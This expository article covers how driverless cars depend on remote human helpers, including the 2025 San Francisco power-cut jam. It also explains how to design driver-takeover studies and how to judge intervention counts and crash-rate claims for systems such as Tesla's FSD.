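That check doesn't catch every error. According to Markey's office, the National Transportation Safety Board, a federal accident investigator, found that a Waymo passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after a helper gave it incorrect information. Waymo and the other companies had assured Markey that their software would reject unsafe advice. A check for obstacles might well find a clear path past a stopped bus, because the danger comes from children who haven't stepped out yet. Markey's office asks whether network delay or the lack of a US driving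 licence contributed, but it offers no evidence that either did.

The helper also depends on the car's cameras and other sensors. If a parked van blocks the cameras' view of the main road, the helper can't see the road either. Someone in the driving seat could lean forward, lower the window or wave to an oncoming driver.

Waymo's helpers don't watch a car continuously, so they join a scene partway through. Suppose an oncoming driver flashes their headlights to let a taxi through, but the taxi stays put and requests help. By the time the helper sees the street, the other driver may have given up and started forward, and the helper can't tell from the current view that the driver had offered to wait.

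A helper who deals with one car at a time may also miss that the obstacle is another car from the same fleet, as in the narrow-street standoff between driverless taxis. Stanford CIS, an internet-law centre at Stanford University, noted that some robotaxis blocked others during the San Francisco power cut. Clearing such a jam may require moving certain cars first, which is hard if the system handles each car separately.

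### Why a normal staffing level fails in a surge

An invented example shows how quickly a queue can form. A company has 300 taxis on the road and 5 helpers on duty. Each car requests help once an hour on average and stays stopped until it gets an answer. The requests arrive at random, averaging 5 a minute. Each one takes a helper 30 seconds on average, so the 5 helpers can answer 10 a minute.

A standard queueing formula, Erlang C, gives the average wait before a helper is free:

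| Requests per minute | Share of helpers' time in use | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 2 s |
| 8 | 80% | 17 s |
| 9 | 90% | 46 s |
| 9.5 | 95% | 105 s |

On a normal day, the company seems to have twice the staff it needs. Then a power cut darkens the traffic lights, and each car asks for help after every 12 minutes of driving. With all 300 cars moving, that makes 25 requests a minute. The helpers, now busy all the time, send 10 cars on their way each minute, and each of those drives for 12 minutes before it stops again:

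cars moving = 10 per minute × 12 minutes = 120

The other 180 cars are stopped in the road for an average of 18 minutes each. The jam forms quickly, with about 114 cars stopped after the first 12 minutes.

Real cars may do better because the software can resolve some questions while the car waits, and the company can call in more staff. But stopped cars also block others, and a chaotic junction can take more than 30 seconds to assess, so the results may be worse. The company would need at least 13 helpers to answer 25 requests a minute, and they would be busy less than 20% of the time on a normal day.

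The company can also reduce the number of requests. If the cars sent requests only a fifth as often at dark junctions, the original five helpers could handle them. Another option is to put fewer cars on the road. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, told Markey that it monitors how busy its helpers are and, if necessary, makes fewer cars available, brings in more helpers or transfers requests to another centre. Withdrawing cars works best before the surge, since a car returning to the depot may still have to cross dark junctions.

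### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's software treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but it sometimes sends a request to a remote helper to confirm that the car can go. Waymo's cars passed more than 7,000 dark traffic lights that day, according to the company's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025).

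Waymo (2026) gave California's utilities commission a timeline of a day when traffic signals went dark. Some signals were out by noon, but the cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 p.m., requests for remote help rose well above the usual level, and helpers took longer to answer. Some cars waited at dark junctions and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its taxi service at about 5:55 p.m. and began parking cars or calling them back to the depot.

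Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reported this as more than 1,500 cars, but many of these must have been repeat stops by the same cars. Over 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. Waymo notes that the total includes stops for other reasons, such as ordinary congestion. But the total also counts a two-minute stop the same as an hour-long one, so it is a poor measure of how long streets were blocked.

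The city's records show more of the effect on the streets. SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) counts 42 reported incidents with driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In three cases, Waymos hindered the fire department:

- Firefighters had to move one at the substation fire itself.
- One delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes.
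- One completely blocked Grant Avenue while crews were responding to another fire.

Another Waymo held up a public transit vehicle for 41 minutes.

The city says its figures are probably too low because staff put their core duties ahead of record-keeping. It also says the cars' effect is hard to separate from that of the power cut. Reports peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended the service, so ending new rides didn't immediately clear the streets.

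Emergency dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders and spent most of the time on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. Waymo told KQED that its roadside staff or tow trucks had retrieved 62 cars and that first responders had moved two. The city says first responders moved at least four.

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that this appeared to be an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. The timeline supports him, since the cars coped until requests came in faster than people could answer them. But the software's threshold for requesting confirmation also contributed. Waymo says it introduced the confirmation checks out of caution during early deployment and is now adapting them to a larger fleet.

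The mobile network was a second possible weak point. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the power cut also knocked out mobile service, though Waymo told the commission that the volume of requests was to blame. An earthquake could cut mobile service and increase requests at the same time, and adding more helpers would not help cars that had lost their connection.

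Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests for help with traffic lights that are out. It can also mark an area as blacked out, so that cars there send fewer requests. This gives up some caution to reduce waiting, as does the company's more assertive driving in ordinary traffic.

### How much the cars depend on people

In February 2026, when Waymo served only six cities, it had about 70 helpers on duty worldwide at any time for some 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43 cars. About half of the helpers worked in the Philippines.

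The staffing figures limit how much human help each ride can receive. Seventy people on duty around the clock provide 11,760 hours of work a week. Waymo was giving more than 400,000 rides a week, so even if the helpers never paused, they could spend no more than about 106 seconds on each ride:

11,760 hours × 3,600 ÷ 400,000 rides ≈ 106 s

That rules out people secretly driving the cars for most of each trip. It doesn't show how often the cars need help, because a ride could include several short requests or none.

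All seven companies refused to tell Markey how often their helpers step in. Waymo called the figure a trade secret and argued that the raw number of requests isn't important for judging its software. Motional disclosed that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and now account for about 6%. This suggests its cars have become better at getting around things like badly parked vans. But Motional didn't give the total number of interactions, so these percentages don't show whether its cars now need less help overall.

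### Who bears the cost of a stopped car

When the software in a single car on a wide road can't determine what to do, it makes sense for the car to stop and request remote help. The passengers lose a minute, but the software doesn't have to guess. Even during the power cut, most of the long stops ended without anyone having to fetch the car.

The case is weaker when a stopped car blocks the road. The car on Grant Avenue held up people who hadn't chosen to ride in it, and dispatchers who didn't work for Waymo were left on hold. Critics argue that the companies save on staff while relying on the city for backup. San Francisco officials told a hearing in March that first responders shouldn't have to remove disabled cars, and Waymo's representatives agreed, according to SFCTA (2026), the county's transportation authority. But the representatives declined to say how long disabled cars had blocked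 traffic or when the company would have more capacity to respond.

San Francisco wants the state to require emergency plans that grow with each company's fleet, and to release the number, length and location of stops. That information would let outsiders check whether a company has enough helpers for an emergency. In *Robotaxis Need Clear Rules*, Tsipursky (2026) argues that regulators should also know which actions a helper can authorize, how companies log those actions and how quickly they can withdraw that authority.

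Since July 2026, a California law has required companies to run a phone line on which first responders can reach a person within 30 seconds. That would have spared the dispatcher a 53-minute call, but it doesn't guarantee that the car will move. San Francisco's deputy fire chief told the March hearing that remote operators sometimes can't move a stalled car, so firefighters have to.

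## Designing and running a takeover study

A takeover study needs a question that a measurement can answer. "Are drivers quick enough?" is too vague, because taking over with half a minute to leave a motorway is a different task from taking over as the car drifts towards an oncoming van. A usable question specifies who starts the takeover, what the software does wrong, who the drivers are and what counts as success. For example, when supervised software fails to give way on a narrow street, how many drivers brake before the last place to pull in?

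The research question also determines when timing starts. If drivers have to notice errors for themselves, the study can't time their responses from a takeover request, and it must also count the drivers who never notice.

### Choosing a setting

| Setting | What researchers control | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Driving simulator | The road, the traffic and the fault, which they can repeat exactly | How people act when they could get hurt |
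| Test track | A staged hazard in front of a real car | Behaviour in ordinary traffic |
| Car with a hidden driver, on public roads | What the car does and when it requests a takeover | The response to a staged emergency, which would endanger other people |
| Recordings of everyday driving | Only which events they select afterwards | What the same driver would have done with other software or an earlier warning |

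In a simulator, researchers can study failed takeovers without anyone getting hurt. In *Behavioral and Physiological Responses to Takeovers in Different Scenarios*, Du, Zhou and colleagues (2024) tested 40 students at the University of Michigan, requesting a takeover exactly 100 m before each obstacle or curve. Five takeovers ended in a simulated crash.

On a test track, researchers can stage a milder conflict in a real car. In the Swedish test of earlier takeover requests, a car pulled out to reveal an inflatable car. This was less realistic than ordinary traffic because the road was otherwise empty, the obstacle couldn't hurt anyone and two researchers sat in the back seat. Pipkorn and colleagues considered it unethical to stage the same scene on a public road. Of the five related studies in Pipkorn's (2021) overview, three staged a conflict, all on test tracks, and the only one on a public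 road did not.

Researchers call a car with a hidden human driver a Wizard-of-Oz vehicle. It lets them study automation that doesn't exist yet in real traffic, but the people running it can affect the results. In the Dutch study of driving assessors, Bazilinskyy and colleagues counted 54 non-urgent takeover requests, 34 urgent ones and 43 takeovers that the participants started themselves. One experimenter issued non-urgent requests relatively often. The others more often let a situation develop, such as a growing gap to the car ahead, and their participants took over unasked more often. The hidden driver also gets tired. Streubel (2020) describes a study near Gothenburg that alternated automated and manual stretches because the hidden driver could work for only a limited time.

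Recordings of everyday driving avoid this staging. ADAS-TO, the collection of 16,446 takeovers, records real drivers in their own cars, but its only camera faces the road, so the clips don't show when a driver looked up. Each clip is also built around a disengagement, so the collection leaves out drivers who should have stepped in and didn't. For one analysis, Wang and Zhou therefore added comparison episodes in which the car was closing on another vehicle and the software stayed on. Of the 1,887 episodes in that analysis, 308 ended in a disengagement, but that proportion isn't a takeover rate, because the researchers chose how many comparison episodes to include.

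### Whether simulator times hold on the road

*Transition to Manual* (Eriksson, Banks and Stanton, 2017) compared 26 people in a simulator with 12 people driving a Tesla on English motorways. Both groups received non-urgent requests to take over. The median response took 4.56 seconds in the simulator and 3.08 seconds on the road, where the slowest took 15.4 seconds.

Real danger may have made the road drivers quicker, but the groups also differed in other ways. Simulator drivers had to find a button on a touchscreen, while road drivers, in a Tesla, could brake, steer or push a stalk. The road drivers had also used driver assistance before and had taken extra training, which the insurance required. The study's data can't separate the causes, but Eriksson and colleagues think these differences played a smaller part, because earlier studies of other in-car tasks found similar gaps between simulator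 and road.

A simulator can be useful even if takeover times in it are longer than on the road. If a louder warning speeds up drivers by a similar proportion in both settings, researchers can use the simulator to choose the warning. This is called relative validity, while absolute validity means that the times match. Eriksson and colleagues found no absolute validity but claimed strong relative validity, based on a correlation of 0.97 between simulator and road times.

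That correlation is weaker evidence than it looks. The two groups had different people in them, so the researchers sorted each group's times from shortest to longest before pairing them. Any two sorted lists rise together, which makes a high correlation almost certain. The result shows that both settings produce many quick responses and a few very slow ones. To show that a simulator correctly predicts the effect of a warning, researchers would have to test the same warnings in both settings.

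*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles, also notes that takeover times in real cars can differ substantially from those in simulators. A designer shouldn't simply subtract 1.5 seconds from a simulator result, because that figure comes from one small comparison of non-urgent motorway takeovers.

### Choosing the event

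The Michigan experiment shows how much the result depends on what the driver has to do. Half the students had to keep their lane on curves, for example after a sensor error. The other half had to change lanes to avoid obstacles, such as a stranded vehicle. Everyone drove on urban roads at 56 km/h and on highways at 97 km/h.

| Event | Road | Average time to first input | Average peak acceleration, in any direction |
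|---|---|---|---|
| Curve | Urban | 2.9 s | 3.8 m/s² |
| Curve | Highway | 3.2 s | 2.7 m/s² |
| Obstacle | Urban | 2.1 s | 3.4 m/s² |
| Obstacle | Highway | 1.8 s | 6.6 m/s² |

Takeovers at curves were gentler on the highway than off it, but takeovers at obstacles were almost twice as harsh on the highway. A study that tested only one kind of event would have found only half of this pattern and might have reported it as a general rule about highways.

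The experiment doesn't show that the type of road caused the difference. Because every request came 100 m before the hazard, drivers had 6.4 seconds' warning on urban roads and only 3.7 seconds on the highway. The highway also had wider curves and a shoulder.

None of the eight events involved a turn across traffic or a narrow street. The only junction, where the traffic lights had failed, came in the training session. This is typical of the field. The Tesla drivers and the participants near Gothenburg took over on motorways, and Wang and Zhou's main analysis leaves out turns. Research on Level 3 systems concentrates on motorways and takeover requests because those systems hand over control on motorways, by issuing a request. *The effect of varying levels of vehicle automation* noted that little research had examined driver-initiated takeovers in non-urgent situations.

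Some methods also leave out the part of the task that matters most to a supervising driver, which is judging whether the software will handle a hazard the driver can already see. In the *PADA-AD Test*, a standardized takeover test, the hazard appears on the screen only when the takeover request sounds, so no one can spot it early and drivers are easier to compare. On a narrow street, however, the driver usually sees the oncoming car first and has to judge whether the software will give way. A study in which the car appears suddenly measures the driver's reflexes rather than this judgement.

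### Choosing and briefing participants

The Michigan students had an average age of 22.8, and the 48 drivers in the Swedish study of takeover requests all worked for Volvo. Researchers can use such groups to test whether one warning works better than another if they assign the warnings at random, but the groups are a poor basis for estimating how many car owners would crash. To estimate that, researchers need to recruit owners of different ages, including people who have used driver assistance for months.

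Instructions to participants can cause the behaviour that researchers later report. The Dutch assessors kept watching the traffic although, according to the 2026 version of the paper by Bazilinskyy and colleagues, they had learned that they didn't have to. An earlier version describes monitoring the system as their "primary task". If the assessors understood it that way, their attentiveness is much less surprising. Researchers could settle such questions by publishing the exact wording of the briefing.

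Practice also changes the results. In *Repeated conditionally automated driving on the road* (2023), 21 people rode in a hidden-driver car on a German commuter motorway for 50 minutes on each of three consecutive days. Bazilinskyy and colleagues cite it among the studies in which takeovers became faster over repeated rides. Another road study, *Drivers' Performance in Non-critical Take-Overs From an Automated Driving System*, found that the transition took less time with repeated exposure.

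Faster takeovers don't necessarily mean that drivers watch the road more. *Driver Visual Attention Before and After Take-Over Requests During Automated Driving* found no significant change in attention to the road over four requests in one day. Drivers may get faster only because they learn which button to press. That would help them respond to the next request, but it would do little to help a driver supervising the software notice a fault when there is no request.

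### Measures and zero points

| Measure | Definition | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| First glance | Time until the driver first looks at the road | Looking isn't the same as understanding |
| First input | Time until the driver brakes or steers beyond a set threshold | A lower threshold gives a shorter time |
| Disengagement | Logged moment at which the software stops controlling the car | It depends on how the car switches off |
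| Minimum TTC | Lowest time to collision during a set period | It has no value if the car isn't closing on anything |
| Peak braking | Strongest deceleration during that period | Hard braking may be late or simply decisive |
| Lane position | Distance from the lane's centre, or how much it varies | On a narrow street, clearance on each side matters more |
| Workload | Driver's own rating of demand, effort and frustration, often on NASA's TLX questionnaire | The driver gives it afterwards, from memory |

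A single experiment can produce several reaction times. After the 9-second request on the Swedish track, drivers took an average of 0.8 seconds to look at the car's display, 2.7 seconds to put a hand on the wheel, 3.4 seconds to look at the road and 4.4 seconds to switch the automation off. Under the international standard ISO 21959, takeover time runs from the request to the start of manual driving. According to Liang and colleagues, some researchers count a hand on the wheel or a button press as the start, while others count the first deliberate input. A common threshold for that input, used by Du and colleagues, is 2 degrees of steering or 10% of the brake pedal's travel.

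The way drivers switch off the automation also affects how long they take to do it. If each extra second of warning added 0.27 seconds, the Swedish drivers with 18 seconds of warning should have taken about 2.4 seconds longer than those with 9. Pipkorn and colleagues found an increase of about 0.6 seconds, and their data were also consistent with no increase. In most of the earlier studies, drivers switched off the automation by braking or steering, so they could wait until the hazard was close. The Swedish drivers first had to hold down two buttons, which gave them a reason to do it straight away.

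A takeover study needs a rule for how to score crashes. Du and colleagues treated minimum TTC as "not applicable" in their five crashes, four of them on the highway. Without those crashes, the highway average was 0.41 seconds. TTC reaches zero in a crash, so counting four of about 40 highway events as zero lowers the average to about 0.37 seconds. The difference is small here, but it would grow with the number of crashes, and excluding them removes the worst results from the measure of danger. Reporting crashes separately, alongside the TTC for the other events, avoids this.

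The zero point, when researchers start timing, can even change which group looks fastest. The Swedish track study measured when drivers in three groups started steering. The request row below is a rough calculation from the published averages.

| Zero point | Cruise control, no request | Request at 9 s | Request at 18 s | Looks quickest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The request | – | About 6.5 s after | About 15 s after | Request at 9 s |
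| The car ahead starts to pull out | 0.47 s after | 0.75 s after | 0.65 s after | Cruise control |
| Reaching the object | 2.8 s before | 2.5 s before | 3.2 s before | Request at 18 s |

All three rows describe the same drivers. Those with 18 seconds' warning had nothing to steer around for most of that time, so counting from the request makes them look slow. Many had also slowed before the car ahead pulled out, so they were farther from the object when they began to steer. The last row matters most for safety because it shows how much time the driver had left.

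Disengagement is a bad starting point for measuring reaction time in driver-initiated takeovers. Braking often switches the software off, so a driver who brakes in good time and one who brakes at the last moment would both get a reaction time close to zero.

### Common errors

- Researchers warn participants that something will happen. Eriksson and colleagues sent requests less than a minute apart. That suits a study of how people carry out a handover, but it can't show whether they would notice a fault.
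- They reuse one surprise. Each Michigan student went through a practice takeover and then four more. Half met the events in reverse order, which spreads the effect of practice evenly but doesn't remove it.
- They report a mean without the distribution, which hides the long tail of slow drivers that Liang and colleagues found across studies. A median, the time that 95% of drivers manage and a plot of every response would show that tail.
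- They let professional drivers stand in for the public. Eriksson and colleagues cite a Google report in which trained test drivers took 0.84 seconds on average, over 272 events. The average across 520 cases from the research literature was 2.72 seconds, according to Liang and colleagues. The events differed as well, so training may explain only part of the gap.

### A study of narrow passing

The following design tests the advice that supervising drivers should decide in advance the point by which the car should have slowed, and take over if it hasn't. All its figures are invented.

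The study takes place on a test track, in a car with a hidden driver. Rows of parked cars leave room for only one vehicle, with one space to pull in before the narrow stretch. A soft, remote-controlled dummy car comes the other way. Participants supervise for 30 minutes, during which their car meets the dummy car ten times and gives way correctly. On the eleventh meeting, it keeps going at 30 km/h without warning. Each participant experiences this fault only once.

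Researchers randomly assign participants to one of two briefings. Both groups are told that they must supervise the software and that it can make mistakes. One group is also told to pick out the last place to pull in on each approach, and to brake if the car hasn't begun to slow in time. A smaller third group drives by hand, to show where people normally start slowing.

The car's position determines the zero point. A car braking at a constant rate b from speed v stops in a distance of v² ÷ (2b). At 30 km/h, that is 23 m with gentle braking of 1.5 m/s² and 5.8 m with hard braking of 6 m/s².

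1. At 0 seconds, the car is 23 m from the space and should begin to slow. The oncoming car has been in view for at least 3 seconds.
2. At 2.1 seconds, the car is 5.8 m away. This is the last moment when hard braking can still stop it at the space.
3. At 2.8 seconds, the car reaches the space. The hidden driver brakes, and the oncoming copy stops well short of it.

The primary outcome is the share of drivers who start braking within 2.1 seconds. Anyone who brakes before the zero point counts as a success and gets a negative time. Pressing the accelerator counts as an intervention but not as a success. The secondary outcomes are first glance, time to first input, peak braking and the smallest clearance to the parked cars.

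The researchers write down the exclusion rules before the first session. They exclude a run if the recording fails, if the car's speed is off by more than 2 km/h at the zero point, or if the oncoming car is more than half a second early or late. They keep the run if the participant's early braking caused the wrong speed. They never exclude people for looking away, falling asleep, doing nothing or choosing an unexpected response. Du and colleagues describe an earlier experiment that excluded ten drivers for changing lanes when its researchers had expected them to brake, although in traffic people often do both.

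For the sample, suppose 60% of drivers brake in time after the ordinary briefing and the researchers want to detect a rise to 80%. For an 80% chance of finding it, with the usual 5% limit on false alarms, each group needs about:

n = 7.85 × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.2) ÷ (0.8 − 0.6)² ≈ 79 drivers

Allowing for failed recordings, that means about 88 people in each of the two main groups. Detecting a rise to only 70% would take more than 350 per group. This is one reason studies with 20 drivers per group so often find no clear difference.

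A pilot with a dozen other people can show whether anyone guesses that a fault is coming. During the study, participants have to keep the fault secret from those who come later. Two people who don't know which briefing each driver received should then code the videos independently.

### Drivers who never intervene

Some participants won't do anything before the hidden driver brakes. No reaction time is recorded for them, so a spreadsheet that averages the recorded times leaves them out without a warning. Roughly half of the supervising drivers who crashed on the Swedish track would have had no steering time to report.

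Invented times for ten drivers from each group show the effect of leaving such people out:

| | Ordinary briefing | Briefing to pick a stopping place |
|---|---|---|
| Time to braking, in seconds | 0.9, 1.1, 1.3, 1.5, 1.7, 2.0, 2.5 | 0.9, 1.2, 1.4, 1.6, 1.7, 1.8, 1.9, 2.0, 2.6 |
| Never braked | 3 | 1 |
| Mean of those who braked | 1.57 s | 1.68 s |
| Median of all ten | 1.85 s | 1.75 s |
| Braked within 2.1 s | 6 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

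Fewer drivers stopped in time after the ordinary briefing than after the new one. But if the researchers drop the people who never braked, the ordinary briefing looks better by about 0.1 seconds. This is because the new briefing got two more people to brake, and they were fairly slow, which raised their group's average time.

The median of all ten drivers avoids the problem. The three inactive drivers would have braked after 2.8 seconds, if at all, so they belong at the slow end of the list even though their exact times are unknown. This works as long as more than half the group brakes. Replacing each missing time with 2.8 seconds gives a mean of 1.94 seconds for the ordinary briefing, but that is a lower limit, since these drivers would have taken longer or never reacted.

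A Kaplan–Meier curve shows the estimated share of drivers who haven't yet braked at each moment, and it can include people whose observation ended early. Wang and Zhou used the method for conflicts that were still unresolved when their equipment lost track of the vehicle ahead. The method assumes that people who drop out early would have behaved like those who remain. That is reasonable if a camera fails at random, but wrong if the hidden driver brakes early whenever a participant seems inattentive, because those participants are the most likely never to intervene. The hidden driver should therefore brake at the same point for everyone, unless someone is in danger.

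## Judging intervention counts and safety claims

Researchers who run a takeover study can fix their definitions before the first session. Most figures that reach the public come from car owners, testing firms and manufacturers, who each count in their own way. These questions, asked in order, help establish what a figure can support:

1. What counted as an intervention? The total may include every disengagement, only those that prevented danger, or even a press on the accelerator that left the software on.
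2. Who drove? A nervous owner takes over sooner than a trained tester, and someone looking for faults will seek out difficult places.
3. On which roads? A long motorway trip may not include a single turn across traffic.
4. With which software version? An update can fix one fault and introduce another.
5. Over what distance, or in how many attempts? Without one of these, a count can't become a rate.
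6. Compared with what? The fairest comparison is the same kind of driving, done by hand in a similar car.

Headlines about crashes often leave out the distance driven. Lambert (2026) reports in *Tesla's record month* that a record 236 crashes involved Tesla's driver assistance in July 2026, four of them fatal. The total could have risen because the software got worse or because people used it more. Tesla says FSD mileage grew about 4.5 times from 2024 to 2025. If use kept growing at a similar pace, the number of crashes could reach a record even if the number per mile fell.

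### More than 500 events in Queensland

Zheng's team recorded more than 500 events in Queensland. They counted an event if the driver had to intervene or if it revealed an important limitation in how the software read the road, so not all of the events were takeovers.

The team used the car every day for more than 100 days and averaged about five events a day, but Zheng doesn't give the distance driven. That rate would mean one event every 4 km if the team drove 20 km a day, or one every 20 km if it drove 100 km a day.

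The project's public archive, *First-hand Reports*, also records successes. Of its first 64 entries, 27 list the outcome as "impressive", and only about a dozen clearly describe the driver taking over. In one entry, about a trailer missing from the car's display, FSD wasn't switched on. In another, the driver deliberately let the car keep ignoring the road markings to see how far it would go. The entries call the software "FSD 2026" without giving a version number. Because the driver chose what to publish, the archive can't show what share of the 500 events were takeovers.

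The team didn't complete a single trip without intervening. How badly this reflects on the software depends on where the trips went and what counted as an intervention. If most trips crossed the small bridge in Zheng's neighbourhood, one fault there could have led to interventions on nearly all of them. Zheng's article doesn't define an intervention, and a nudge on the accelerator may have counted as one.

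One of the project's figures comes closer to a rate. The team had to intervene more than 90% of the time at time-restricted speed limits, such as school zones, but FSD passed 649 of 652 school-zone tests on Tesla's European test routes. Both figures can be right. In Queensland, the car once obeyed a school-zone limit in the evening, long after it had ended, and that fault would never appear on a route where the limit always applies.

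The Queensland record is most useful as a list of recurring faults. Zheng found that most incidents involved everyday situations, so drivers can learn where to expect trouble and road authorities can repaint confusing markings. The record can't show whether FSD makes mistakes more often than another system or than it did a year earlier.

### AMCI Testing in 2024 and 2026

AMCI Testing (2024), a firm that evaluates cars, drove FSD for more than 1,000 miles (1,600 km) on city streets, rural two-lane roads, mountain roads and motorways. Its drivers intervened more than 75 times, or about once every 13 miles (21 km). With 75 interventions, random variation alone means the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly one every 11 miles to one every 17 miles.

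According to AMCI Testing's *Far from perfect results underscore a growing need for regulatory standards* (2024), the firm counted the times drivers had to take control because the software put the occupants, other motorists or the public at risk. A slow turn that only annoyed the driver would not count. *Tesla Full Self-Driving 'Occasionally Dangerously Inept' In 1,000-Mile Independent Test* (Dnistran, 2024) describes the car running a red light at night and crossing a double yellow line into oncoming traffic. AMCI's director said the software could handle the same junction many times and then inexplicably fail.

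Reports from FSD users differ greatly from AMCI's results. Electrek cites more than 14,000 miles of user reports on version 12.5.1, one of the two versions AMCI tested. Those users averaged 31 miles between disengagements and 174 miles between critical ones. The critical disengagements are the closer match because AMCI counted only risky behaviour. By that measure, AMCI's drivers intervened about 13 times as often.

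The gap is too large to be due to chance. The users chose when to switch the software on and which disengagements to call critical, while AMCI's drivers followed a protocol and drove some mountain roads. Nobody can say which figure better describes an ordinary commute without knowing how much each difference mattered.

Even small updates changed how the car drove. AMCI Testing found that the car left the fast lane for a motorway exit only 0.2 miles before the ramp with version 12.5.1, and only 0.1 miles before it with version 12.5.3. At 65 mph, a car covers 0.1 miles in about 5.5 seconds. An intervention total that combines both versions doesn't fully describe either.

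AMCI also suggested a target taken from automatic landing systems for airliners, which in the 1970s had to fail less than once in 150,000 landings. But AMCI's own figure counts interventions per mile, and a mile of driving isn't equivalent to a landing. Failures per left turn or per junction would be a closer comparison.

For its next evaluation, AMCI Testing (2026) drove FSD version 14.3.4 for over 1,000 miles, all in fair weather. It reported in July that the software had dramatically improved, with strong lane positioning and control of the car. Its main complaint was now several route-planning errors, which it called unacceptable. It also warned that smoother driving would lead people to supervise less closely.

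The firm's release gives no number of interventions, so readers can't tell whether the rate fell by half or by 95%. Good weather may also have helped. AMCI planned to test in rain and fog next.

Secondhand summaries can make such results harder to interpret. *Tesla’s Full Self-Driving shows progress but safety and navigation concerns linger* (Cannon, 2026) lists frequent lane-positioning mistakes among AMCI's findings but also says evaluators found lane positioning good.

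### A 99% pass rate on six routes

Tesla's evidence for European regulators includes more than 230,000 scenario tests on fixed routes in Amsterdam, Barcelona, Copenhagen, Munich, Paris and Rome. Each test is one encounter with a feature such as a roundabout, crossing or traffic light. The car fails the test if the safety driver has to disengage the software to keep the drive safe or prevent a traffic violation. Tesla reports no safety-critical events.

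FSD passed 98.9% of the roundabout tests, failing 74 of 6,974, or about one in 94. At that rate, an owner who drives through four roundabouts a day would experience a failure about every three and a half weeks. FSD did worse at stop signs, failing 191 of 2,707 tests, or about one in 14. These results barely measure overcaution, because a car that waits through several usable gaps before entering a roundabout could still pass, as long as the safety driver lets it wait.

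Across all the features, the car failed 2,267 tests, just under 1%. Tesla's cars drove the routes 611 times, which comes to about 22,900 km. There was therefore one failed test for about every 10 km:

22,900 km ÷ 2,267 ≈ 10 km

The car met about ten test features in each kilometre, so its 99% pass rate, though it looks high, meant a failure every 10 km.

The number of takeovers may differ from the number of failed tests. One disengagement at a junction could fail the tests for both the traffic light and the crossing, so there could be fewer takeovers than failed tests. But Tesla left out disengagements between the predefined features, so some takeovers weren't counted. The routes also deliberately included many difficult places, so an ordinary 10 km drive should go better.

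### What zero events can show

A long run without a dangerous event doesn't mean that the risk is zero. Suppose each test has the same chance p of producing one. The chance of getting through n tests without any is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives the highest p that is still reasonably compatible with seeing none:

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 230,000 tests, the limit is about 1 in 77,000. If a trip includes 50 such encounters, that is about 1 in 1,500 trips. Someone who makes two trips a day could still have a dangerous event about every two years, and a fleet of 100,000 such drivers could have about 130 a day. The true rate may be far lower, but these tests can't show that.

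The calculation assumes that the tests are independent and represent the roads where people will use the software. Tesla repeated each route about 100 times on average, so the 230,000 tests cover only about 2,300 different road features. If danger depended entirely on the place, as with a confusing bridge, the repeat runs would add no information. The limit would then be about 1 dangerous place in 750, and a trip past 50 unfamiliar features could have up to a 1 in 15 chance of including a dangerous one.

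That is an extreme assumption, because traffic and light change from one run to the next. But location clearly had some effect, since 58 of the 95 failures to keep out of bus lanes happened on daytime runs in what appears to be a single city.

A trained safety driver also sat in the car throughout. If the car set off into a short gap and the driver braked in time, the test counted as a failure but might not have counted as a safety-critical event. The limit of 1 in 77,000 therefore applies to the software when a professional, rather than an ordinary owner, is watching it.

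Tesla similarly says its engineering cars drove about 1 million miles with FSD in Europe without a collision "due to FSD performance". At the collision rates Tesla gives for Europeans driving its cars manually, with the same mix of roads, drivers would have about one collision on average over that distance, and none about a third of the time. The manual-driving rates also include crashes that other people caused, which Tesla's wording may exclude for FSD.

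### Collision rates for software and driver together

Tesla's figures for customers' cars cover far more driving. The table gives major collisions in North America from January to October 2025. A collision is major if an airbag or similar restraint goes off. The comparison cars are Teslas with automatic emergency braking and other active safety features.

| Type of road | FSD, per million miles | Driven by hand, per million miles | Difference | Share of FSD miles | Share of miles driven by hand |
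|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motorways | 0.12 | 0.21 | 45% lower | 63% | 46% |
| Main roads | 0.14 | 0.46 | 69% lower | 11% | 10% |
| Busier town streets | 0.38 | 0.76 | 50% lower | 22% | 33% |
| Local streets | 0.60 | 1.00 | 40% lower | 4% | 11% |

Separating road types matters because people use FSD more on motorways, where crashes are rarer per mile. With all roads combined, FSD's crash rate is 61% lower than the rate for driving by hand. If both had the same mix of roads as the miles driven by hand, FSD's rate would be about 48% lower.

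Tesla also counts a collision against FSD if the software was on at any point in the five seconds before it, so a crash still counts if the driver took control half a second before impact. The rule is sensible, but it doesn't cover crashes in which the driver took control six seconds before impact.

Tesla acknowledges that its fleet figures don't control for traffic density, weather, time of day or the complexity of the situation. It says readers should interpret them as associations, "not as causal estimates from a randomized experiment". An invented example shows why this matters. Suppose half the miles on town streets are easy, with 0.4 collisions per million, and half are hard, with 1.2. People driving by hand cover both equally and average 0.8. If drivers use FSD for 90% easy miles, its rate is:

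0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 1.2 = 0.48

That is 40% lower even though the software has made no difference. A driver who takes the wheel before every difficult left turn would produce this kind of sorting. Sorting would less easily explain the whole 69% on main roads, because in this example the rate would fall by only 50% even if the driver used FSD only for easy miles.

The result also depends on the comparison group. FSD's major-collision rate was 71% to 90% lower than that of older Teslas without active safety features. Most of those cars are early models, so the comparison mixes the effect of the software with the effects of a newer car and automatic braking. On motorways, FSD's American rate was about the same as that of manually driven Teslas in Europe, where driving is safer. On local streets, it was 4% lower, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

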